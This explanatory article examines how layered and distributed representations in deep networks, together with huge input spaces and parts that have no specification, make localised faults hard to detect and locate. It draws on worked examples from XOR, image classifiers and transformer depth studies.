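# Hierarchical feature learning in deep networks and the difficulty of finding localised faults

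## What is a layered representation, and what is a localised fault?

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The rules that the layers follow are not written by hand but come from a training procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical settings, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. During training, the layers come to represent properties of the input, which researchers call features. Early layers respond to simple patterns, such as an edge in a picture, and later layers combine these into more abstract ones, such as a face. Researchers call this process hierarchical feature learning.

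Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that programmers divide ordinary software into modules with clear interfaces, so that they can check or repair one module without going through the rest. Neural networks also have visible parts, but it is unclear whether those parts match meaningful units of work, and engineers mostly treat a network as a single block. If one small part is defective, they may struggle to find it. The question here is whether the layers cause this difficulty, and answering it requires some definitions first.

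### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron is a single unit inside a layer. Its output for a given input is one number, its activation. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, a method for repairing image classifiers, give the standard formula. The neuron multiplies each activation nᵢ from the previous layer by a weight wᵢ, then adds up the products and a constant b, the bias:

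N = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ + b

An activation function then transforms the total. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and biases stay the same after training, but the activations change with the input. A bad weight is therefore always present, but it may cause bad activations on only some inputs.

If f₁ is the function that the first layer computes, f₂ the second, and so on up to layer L, the whole network is the composition

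f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

Each layer ℓ of a deep network computes a list of activations h_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), starting from the input h₀. Each h_ℓ describes the same input in a new way, and the sequence h₁, h₂, …, h_L is called a layered representation. In this plain design, layer 3 receives information about the input only through h₂. A wrong number in h₂ affects the output only through the later layers, which may amplify, transform or cancel the error.

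Language models mostly use a variant, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each block of the network computes an update from the stream and adds it back in:

r_ℓ = r_{ℓ−1} + B_ℓ(r_{ℓ−1})

Here r₀ encodes the token itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that after L blocks the stream equals r₀ plus every update so far. Each block contains an attention layer, whose parallel "heads" move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary set of neurons that works on each token separately.

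Because the updates add up, every later block receives what an early block contributed, right or wrong. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream carries the results of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. The stream's coordinates also have no special meaning, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So although a faulty head has a definite location, the wrong value it adds to the stream need not be confined to any one coordinate.

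### Local and distributed codes

How a network arranges its neurons in layers is separate from how it uses them to represent things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) set out the distinction between local and distributed codes that the field still uses. In a local code, each thing has its own neuron. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each thing, and each neuron helps represent many things. An example with four concepts and four neurons is enough to show the difference.

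| Concept | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Suppose the first neuron fails and always outputs 0. Under the local code, cat becomes 0000 and can no longer be identified, while the other three concepts are intact. Testing all four concepts shows what broke and where. Under the distributed code, cat becomes 0100, which is one digit away from both the correct pattern for cat and the pattern for car. The damaged pattern for dog is likewise equally close to the correct patterns for dog and truck. Two concepts have become unreliable, and the surviving neurons still carry part of each.

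The second neuron in the distributed code is active for cats and cars. An observer might well call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. But it could also stand for "the smaller of the pair", which would be a valid feature.

Hinton and colleagues tested the effect of damage on a simulated network that had learned to link 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units. The intact network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and did not make the network lose any word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times. In 83 of those failures, more than half, it produced exactly the meaning of another word, so the output looked normal. This happened partly because the output units were connected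 to one another and settled into a familiar pattern over several steps. A plain layered network lacks these connections.

Distributed codes can represent information precisely with fewer neurons. If n neurons record a point in a k-dimensional space and each covers its own small zone with no overlap, precision grows only with the kth root of n. Hinton and colleagues show that if the zones are large and overlap, precision grows as n·rᵏ⁻¹, where r is the radius of each zone. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the precision by 2⁵, or 32, even though each neuron alone locates the point less precisely. The scheme works only when few features are present at once. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks go further and represent more features than they have neurons.

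However, the same chapter describes representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", meaning that separate modules handle very different kinds of thing, while each representation is spread out within its module. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) similarly argues that unspecialised neurons do not rule out modules in a trained network, because a module may occupy a set of directions that cut across many neurons. It proposes removing two such sets in turn to see whether each removal damages one computation and spares the other. On that view, a fault could be confined to one module and still affect many neurons.

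### Circuits, ablation and patching

Researchers who want to locate a behaviour in a network often look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they propose as its mechanism. Olah and colleagues (2020) started this line of work on image models with *Zoom In*. Definitions vary in strictness. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines a circuit as the minimal part of the network that is faithful to the network's behaviour on a task. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces that behaviour when experimenters replace the activations of everything outside it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that most work does not claim to have found the smallest such part. As a circuit grows, its faithfulness rises quickly and then slowly, so researchers commonly stop a little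 short of a faithfulness of 1 and leave out many minor connections. A fault in one of those connections would lie outside the published circuit.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The experimenter has to put something in its place, and the choice affects the result. Zero is the simplest replacement, though a zero activation has no special meaning inside most networks. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three alternatives: the component's average over a set of examples, its value on a different example, or a constant learned for the purpose.

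Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that deals only with the language of the sentence has no effect, because both prompts are in English.

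Patching can miss a component that contributes to a fault. Suppose component C fires when either A or B does. Breaking only one of them changes nothing, because the other still makes C fire, so breaking components one at a time misses both. If C needs both A and B, the same test finds both. Restoring healthy values one component at a time, in a run on a corrupted prompt, finds A and B when either is enough but misses them when C needs both. Real transformers contain backup components that behave roughly like the "either" case. When a behaviour survives damage because of these backups, researchers call it self-repair.

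The information that single-component patching misses can be calculated. Suppose component A feeds component B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. When an experimenter patches A, B recomputes, and if the connection is linear, the pair moves along a line b = ma + c. When the experimenter patches B, A keeps its normal value a₀. In both experiments (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero, so adding any multiple of it to a theory of the mechanism gives a different theory that fits the same data. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate this loss for cubic polynomial theories. With two components, such theories have 10 degrees of freedom, of which the experiments determine 7, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, the experiments determine 16 of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

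The gap may matter less in practice than in the algebra. Kadu and colleagues tested one well-studied connection between two heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model popular for such work. When they changed the upstream head, the downstream head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They regard this result as exploratory.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as a departure from correct service that reaches the user. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. In a network, a bad weight would be a fault, the wrong activation it produces an error, and the wrong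 label on a photograph a failure. A localised fault is confined to a small set of weights or neurons. Many defects are not localised, such as those caused by misleading training examples, which may be spread across all the weights with no single faulty component to find.

A fault often does not lead to a failure. It stays dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the output because the system does not use the wrong value, overwrites it, or hides it through redundancy. Avižienis and colleagues remark that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to build a system with no unintended redundancy.

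Detecting a fault, locating it and verifying its absence are different tasks. Detecting a fault requires one input that produces a wrong output. Locating it requires an argument that connects the wrong output to a particular component. Verifying its absence requires showing that no input produces the failure, and testing every possible input is infeasible for inputs of realistic size. Even a 28 by 28 image in which each pixel is either black or white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, about 10²³⁶.

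All of these tasks need a standard of correctness. Software engineers call the problem of judging whether an output is right the oracle problem, and they have workable answers for ordinary programs. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the usual routine, in which programmers run many tests, use an oracle to mark each run as passed or failed, and rank the program's statements by how suspicious the pattern of results makes them. They then inspect the statements in that order. This works because programmers can ask what a suspicious function is for and test it on its own. For example, a function that sorts a list should return the list in order.

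A hidden neuron has no specification of what it should do. Nobody decided, for example, what the 500th neuron of layer 12 should output for a picture of a dog. Formal verification of networks uses properties of the form "for any input of this kind, the network produces an output that…". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that these properties constrain the network's inputs and outputs, but not its internals. Usman and colleagues faced this problem when repairing networks. For the last layer they could use the correct label as the oracle, but for an inner layer it was unclear what to use. They instead recorded which neurons are on and which are off when the network classifies correctly, and treated that pattern as the specification. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes similar patterns for formal verification. Such a pattern describes what the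 network usually does, so a fault already present when the pattern was recorded can become part of the specification.

### A fault in a four-neuron-sized world

A very small network shows how these difficulties arise. The exclusive-or function, XOR, outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A single threshold neuron cannot compute it from the inputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, describe the remedy, a hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on. Let

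h₁ = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1], h₂ = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2], y = h₁ − h₂

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The unit h₁ detects "at least one" and h₂ detects "both", and subtracting h₂ removes the case that XOR excludes. Now break the network in two ways. Either h₂ sticks at 0, or the weight from h₂ to the output, normally −1, becomes 0.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y, healthy | y, h₂ stuck at 0 | y, weight set to 0 |
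|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With h₂ stuck, the network fails only on (1, 1). The fault doesn't affect the output on the other three inputs because h₂ should be 0 there anyway. A tester who picks three inputs at random, with repeats allowed, therefore has a 42% chance of missing it. The lost weight gives the same four outputs, so testing the network's outputs can't distinguish the two faults. They need different repairs, though, because restoring the weight doesn't fix a stuck unit.

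On the input (1, 1), h₂ outputs 0 if it is stuck and 1 if its outgoing weight is lost. Patching also distinguishes the two faults. If we force the value leaving h₂ to 1, the network's output recovers if the unit was stuck but stays wrong if the weight is gone. However, raising the threshold of h₂ from 2 to 3 also prevents the unit from ever firing. Every activation on every input then matches the stuck case, so only inspecting the threshold itself would show the cause.

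That inspection works because the designer of this network knows what h₂ is for. In a trained network, the analyst has to infer this, and more than one answer may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested networks trained to compute Boolean functions (functions of true-or-false inputs, like XOR) and small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways.

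### The claim under test

The claim is that layering and distribution make local faults hard to find. Layering would hide a fault because later stages transform the error before anyone sees its effect. Distribution would hide one because a damaged neuron does a little harm to many concepts and leaves none of them clearly broken. Both mechanisms are plausible, and the word-learning network of 1986 demonstrates the effect of distribution on a small scale. But faults are also hard to find in the XOR network, even though it has only one hidden layer and each hidden unit has a clear job. Its faults do not change the output for most inputs and are impossible to tell apart from outside. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the number of possible inputs and the lack of any specification for the parts.

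Trained networks also differ in how well they can be split into smaller components. Lee and colleagues tried to split classifiers without changing their decisions on borderline inputs, where a small change can flip the answer. This largely worked for language transformers but often failed for vision models. Both kinds are layered, so layering alone cannot explain the difference.

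## What do early layers detect, and what do later layers build from it?

How easily an engineer can trace a wrong value in an early layer depends on what the later layers do with it. If later layers assemble parts into wholes, a broken detector for one part should impair recognition of every whole that contains it. If they mostly make small corrections to a running estimate, a single bad layer among dozens may barely affect the output. Image classifiers assemble parts, although they also rely on texture more than textbooks suggest. Language models are harder to interpret, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 support different conclusions.

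### From the visual cortex to learned edges

The idea of a feature hierarchy comes from neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex, which they had found by recording from single cells while showing an animal bars and edges. A simple cell responds best to a bar at one orientation and one position. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it tolerates shifts in position, and its receptive field (the region of the scene that affects it) is about twice as large. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell adds up inputs from cells that respond to spots of light along a line, and that a complex cell pools simple cells that share an orientation but respond to slightly different positions. Serre, in *Hierarchical Models of the Visual System*, traces a long line of computer models back to this work.

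Some units combine different features into a more complex one, while others pool copies of the same feature from neighbouring positions. Repeating these two steps produces a hierarchy. In the brain, receptive fields grow from about one degree of the visual field in the primary visual cortex to several degrees in the inferotemporal cortex, where some cells respond to faces. Kunihiko Fukushima built the same principle into a computer model, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Models of this family often pool by taking the largest value.

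Pooling can hide faults. Suppose a pooling unit takes the maximum of four edge detectors whose activations are 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Its output is 0.9. If the second detector sticks at 0, the output drops to 0.3, but if any of the others sticks at 0, the output stays the same. Taking the maximum makes the output less sensitive to an edge's position, but it also hides a detector stuck at 0 on every input where a neighbour responds more strongly.

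Fukushima's design fixed the order of the stages in advance. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) showed in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* that a network could learn from unlabelled photographs what each stage should detect. Its first layer learned edge detectors, the second object parts and the third whole objects. They drew each first-layer filter as a small picture of its weights, and each second-layer filter as a weighted sum of those pictures.

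Their network learned one layer at a time. Once a layer had finished training, they froze its weights and used its activations as the input for the next. They also had to make pooling work in a probabilistic model. Within each block of C × C detectors, at most one may be on, and the pooling unit is on exactly when one of them is. A 2 × 2 block then has 5 possible states instead of 16. If detector i receives an input signal Iᵢ from below, the probability that it is the one switched on is

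P(i) = exp(Iᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ))

where the 1 stands for the state in which every detector is off. Higher layers could also send signals down, so the network could infer a hidden part of an object from the rest of it. Most modern image classifiers run in one direction only, and a later layer cannot correct an earlier one in this way.

### Looking inside a trained classifier

Drawing weights as pictures works well for the first layer, because its inputs are pixels. The weights of a deeper layer connect to other features, so drawing them produces no recognisable picture. To show what deeper layers detect, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet images to tell 1,000 classes apart. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and reversed the network's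 operations down to the pixels. Pooling can't be reversed exactly because it discards the position of the largest value, so they recorded those positions during the forward pass and used them in the reversal. The resulting image shows the structures that caused the activation.

For each feature they projected the nine strongest activations in the validation images. The layers differed clearly.

| Layer | What strongly activated its features |
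|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, and printed text |
| 4 | More class-specific parts, such as dog faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as dogs and keyboards |

The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. Small shifts of the image changed the first layer's activations drastically but the top layer's much less.

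Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find a defect. In the leading classifier of the time, the first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns but little in between, and the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too sparsely. They reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the spacing between them from 4 pixels to 2. The new network had cleaner features and classified better. This fault was easy to locate because anyone who knows what an image filter should look like can recognise a bad one.

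"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows that a strong activation in a deeper layer isn't always important to the classification. The researchers slid a grey square across test images and measured how the strongest layer-5 feature and the final classification changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face weakened the feature and lowered the probability of the correct class, and the network answered "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so an engineer who started with the most active feature would have examined the wrong one.

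Another of their tests shows that layer 7 distinguishes less than layer 5 between specific parts of a face and random patches. They covered the same part of the face in five dog pictures and measured how consistently the features changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose gave scores of 0.067 to 0.079, against 0.107 for random patches. In layer 7, the scores were 0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random patches, a difference well within the margin of error. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this is because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

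### How a car detector works

Olah and colleagues studied the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, to learn how it computes a neuron's response. A picture of what activates the neuron doesn't show this. Their best-known example is a neuron that responds to cars in mixed4c, a layer past the middle of the network. It receives input from earlier neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies.

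InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron covers a small window of the previous layer and has a separate weight for each feature at each position in that window. If a(f, p) is the activation of feature f at position p, the car neuron computes

s = b + Σ w(f, p) · a(f, p)

over all features and positions, and ReLU then turns a negative s into 0. The weights are positive for windows at the top and for wheels at the bottom. The network has therefore learned how the parts of a car are arranged as well as which parts it has.

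A simplified version with invented weights and only two positions shows how this works.

| Feature | Weight at top | Weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Window | +2 | −1 |
| Wheel | −1 | +2 |
| Car body | 0 | +1 |

Let b = −2, and let each detector output 1 where its part is present. An upright car, with windows above and the wheels and body below, scores 2 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 3. An upside-down car scores −1 − 1 + 0 − 2 = −4, so the neuron doesn't activate. Now suppose the wheel detector breaks and always outputs 0. The upright car then scores 1, which is also what a working network gives a car whose wheels are hidden behind a hedge. The car neuron's activation alone therefore can't distinguish a broken detector from an obstruction. To find the fault, an engineer would go back one layer and test the wheel detector on pictures of wheels, which is possible because it detects a recognisable part.

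That advantage is lost in the next layer, where InceptionV1 has no equally pure car detector. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues explain this as a way of saving neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. On their account, the missing wheel would appear as a slightly weaker signal in a group of dog neurons. By 2026, however, researchers were reinterpreting the same network's neurons.

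Smaller features have similar circuits. Curve detectors in an earlier layer, mixed3b, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation, placed along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. When Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand to follow this rule, the artificial detectors behaved much like the learned ones. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, their follow-up survey of InceptionV1's first five layers found a progression from raw pixels to boundaries, simple shapes such as spirals and triangles, eyes, and crude detectors for very small heads.

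Some circuits contain parallel pathways that interact. The network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways across several layers. These pathways inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. A fault that weakens one pathway would also reduce its inhibition of the other, so both would produce wrong values.

The evidence for these circuits is strong, but it covers a small part of the network. Even for curve detectors, Olah and colleagues found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. They chose examples they could explain, so we can't tell from them how much of the network works this way.

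### Counting detectors and separating layers

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues studied this more systematically. They collected images in which people had outlined 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, materials, parts and objects. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared those regions with the outlines. They counted the neuron as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered together. In the classifier AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, while those for objects and parts became much more common by the fifth. This is consistent with the hierarchy that Zeiler and Fergus had seen in selected examples.

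The threshold is lenient, though. If a neuron's active region and the outlined concept each cover 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough to meet it. A neuron can therefore count as a "wheel detector" and also respond to many other things, so its label is only a weak guide to whether it is working properly.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Jason Yosinski and colleagues asked whether a network's layers work independently of one another. They divided ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained a network on each. They then copied the first n layers of a network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. Features from the lowest layers worked almost as well on the other 500 classes, which suggests they are general, but features from higher layers transferred less well.

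Yosinski and colleagues also froze a network's lower layers and retrained the upper layers on the same classes as before. The frozen layers already suited the task, so the new layers only had to relearn what the old ones had done. Surprisingly, accuracy dropped when the cut between frozen and retrained layers fell in the middle of the network, around the fourth or fifth layer, though not when it was near the bottom or top. The researchers concluded that features in neighbouring layers had co-adapted, meaning that they had developed together in a way that training one side alone could not recover. When they trained the frozen layers as well, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

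Co-adaptation, in which layers adjust to each other during training, makes it hard to repair one layer on its own. Lee, Grosse and colleagues finished training each layer of their network before starting the next, so no layer could adapt to later ones. Modern networks train all layers at once. Replacing a faulty middle layer with one that computes equally good features might still cause failures, because the next layer depends on the particular features the old one provided.

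### Wholes or textures?

Some researchers dispute the claim that networks build edges into parts and parts into objects. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested it in 2019 with images whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People overwhelmingly named the shape. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, chose the shape in about 22% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. When they trained the same kind of network on images with randomised painting-like textures, the figure rose to about 81%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

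In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed that a network can do well on the standard test with little information about how the parts of an image are arranged. Their BagNets classify each small patch of an image separately and add up the evidence, ignoring where the patches lie. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a typical input image, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time.

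BagNets show that high accuracy on ImageNet is not evidence of a hierarchy of parts. They don't show that other networks work the same way, and the car detector's position-dependent weights are direct evidence that InceptionV1 uses some information about how parts are arranged. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that people often fail to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar case in a layer-5 feature. The images that activated it most strongly seemed unrelated until the projection showed that it responded to grass in the background.

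Whether a detector's response counts as a fault depends on which feature the detector has learned. If a supposed dog detector responds to a fur coat, it may be broken, or it may be a working fur detector that was mislabelled.

### Stages in language models

Text has no obvious counterpart to edges and wheels, so researchers first looked for the levels that linguists use. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Ian Tenney and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic properties from the layers of BERT, a 2018 language model. On average, information about parts of speech became available earliest, followed by sentence structure, then the roles that words play in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The order could differ for individual sentences. A probe measures only whether information is present, and the model might not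 use it.

More recent work finds less sharp boundaries between levels. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) measures how many independent directions a model's representations vary in around a given text, and tests which properties of the text predict that number. The researchers measured each property's importance by scrambling its values and checking how much worse the predictions became. In early layers, the number of tokens was the best predictor in all three models. In middle layers, the top five predictors for every model included the proportions of common nouns and proper nouns, as well as average token length, which had already mattered in early layers. In late layers, no single property ranked first in all three models. The researchers concluded that depth changes how much each kind of information matters, rather than replacing one kind with another.

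Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark proposed a different division in 2024, with four stages based on what the layers do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) summarises these stages. The first layers join tokens into meaningful units. The next build features, later ones combine these into candidate predictions, and the last suppress irrelevant features to settle the final answer. Lad and colleagues found that skipping a middle layer damaged the output much less than skipping an early or late one, so a faulty middle layer should be harder to notice.

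Curth and colleagues followed a prediction through these stages with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. They gave models short stories about families that ended in a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so the next token had to be a relation such as "grandson". In every model, family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

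In almost all the models, the final layers then made the family relations less probable again. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning was an extreme example. On stories with ten links, up to 50% of its answers were correct at intermediate layers, but only 10% were correct at the last layer, where its top prediction was often a blank line of underscores. Curth and colleagues think the unfamiliar prompt format may partly explain this, since later training had taught the model to expect certain formats. The case is encouraging for fault localisation because it separates errors where the model never computed the correct relation from those where it computed the relation and then lost it in the last few layers.

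### From Dallas to Austin

The stages of a network describe its average behaviour over many inputs, but researchers can also trace a single inference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a trained substitute built from more interpretable features, then followed how one feature affected another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

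This is composition, as in the car detector, because a later step uses the result of an earlier one. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Having two paths makes faults harder to diagnose, because if the step from Dallas to Texas broke, the direct path might still produce the right answer. The fault would then show up only with a less familiar city.

Models of that period were inconsistent at combining facts in this way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reports results on questions whose first and last elements were unlikely to have appeared together in the training data. The best models succeeded up to 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. One successful trace therefore doesn't establish that a model has a general mechanism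 for combining facts.

### Do later layers compose or refine?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested whether harder problems need more layers, as would be expected if layers build on one another, and found no such effect. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, and mathematical problems, where earlier studies had found models most sensitive to losing layers.

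They first compared the size of each layer's update with that of the residual stream. Updates became much smaller around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how the later updates changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction but had little effect on what the following layers computed and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and does not produce intermediate results for other layers to use.

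To test whether difficulty matters, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

d = Σ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

Here e_ℓ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ. In a four-layer model with effects of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the score is 1.25, and with equal effects it is 2.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematical problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. When linear maps were trained to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, each layer corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth, as if the larger model did the same work in smaller steps.

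Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways layers could work together. Layers could compose features into more abstract ones, move the hidden state along a smooth path in small steps, or act as an ensemble in which many similar layers make rough estimates whose errors partly cancel. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by close to 90 degrees, while the layers between them made much smaller turns of similar size. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers contributed about evenly. The directions of successive updates were only weakly related, which is evidence against a smooth path.

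The ensemble account also predicts how error should fall with depth. If ℓ layers each contribute an equal share of an estimate, and their errors are independent with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/ℓ, so doubling the number of layers should halve this part of the error. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla, a family of models from 2022, and found that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as 1/ℓ raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the prediction. This evidence is indirect, because a smooth path can produce the same power under some conditions.

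If a network's layers act like an ensemble, a fault in a middle layer is hard to find because it does little damage. In an ensemble of 30 layers, an error in one layer's estimate shifts the average by a thirtieth of that error. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes a comparable pattern in 26 protein models, where the useful computation is often concentrated in some layers and the rest mainly refine it. This robustness comes from redundancy rather than from abstract features disguising an error.

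Other evidence from 2026 casts some doubt on that picture. Curth and colleagues used family stories whose difficulty they could vary more precisely than earlier studies had, from 2 to 10 links, and the answer was always a single token. In most smaller models, the right answers began to appear at the same layer regardless of difficulty. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they appeared several layers earlier for easy stories. Patching experiments also indicated that models generally used more layers to gather information from longer stories. These effects were limited in the pretrained models and clearer in models the researchers had trained further on the task, especially when that training did not have to preserve general language ability.

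### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence between layers more directly. Layer i adds an update gᵢ(h) to the residual stream h. If layer j comes later, it receives h + gᵢ(h) instead of h. The part of its update that exists only because layer i was there is

U = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

Suppose h is the number 1, layer i always adds 1, and layer j adds the square of whatever it receives. Alone, layer j would add 1² = 1. After layer i, it receives 2 and adds 2² = 4. The difference, U, is 3, which studying either layer alone would not reveal. Dividing U by the actual update of 4 gives a relative size of 0.75. If layer j always added the same amount, U would be 0.

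For more layers, Kim and Lim run every subset of the chosen set T, skip the rest of T, and combine the results with alternating signs:

U_T(h) = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} F^S(h)

where F^S(h) is the result of running only the layers in S. Everything that a smaller group of layers can account for cancels out. What is left requires the whole set.

They applied this to groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven models with released versions from different points in training. The joint part grew during training in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-410M, its relative size for pairs rose from 0.35 at the start of training to 0.62 at the end. For groups of six it rose from 0.02 to 0.98, so it ended about as large as the last layer's whole update. The parts can point in different directions, so this ratio can exceed 1 and isn't a share of the update. In the 7-billion-parameter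 model Amber, the ratio for groups of six reached only 0.37.

The joint part also matters for the output. In all 35 cases, when Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream, the model's predictions were worse than when they subtracted a random vector of the same size at the same place. In the largest models, the difference exceeded a factor of 100.

Liu and colleagues had examined the same small model, Pythia-410M, and concluded that most of its layers don't compose. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues measured the size and direction of the updates, and two updates can point in unrelated directions even when one depends on the other. Kim and Lim measured that dependence by skipping layers, which gives the remaining layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Some of the joint effect may be a reaction to this. The safest reading is that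 middle layers make small, partly redundant changes that still depend on earlier layers.

Joint effects make faults harder to localise. If a wrong output depends on something that six layers compute together, a fault in any of them could cause it, and an engineer who examines the layers one at a time will not see the interaction. A systematic search requires 64 partial runs for each group of six layers. A 32-layer model has 27 groups of six adjacent layers, which is manageable, but 906,192 groups if the layers need not be adjacent.

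### Newer models and newer designs

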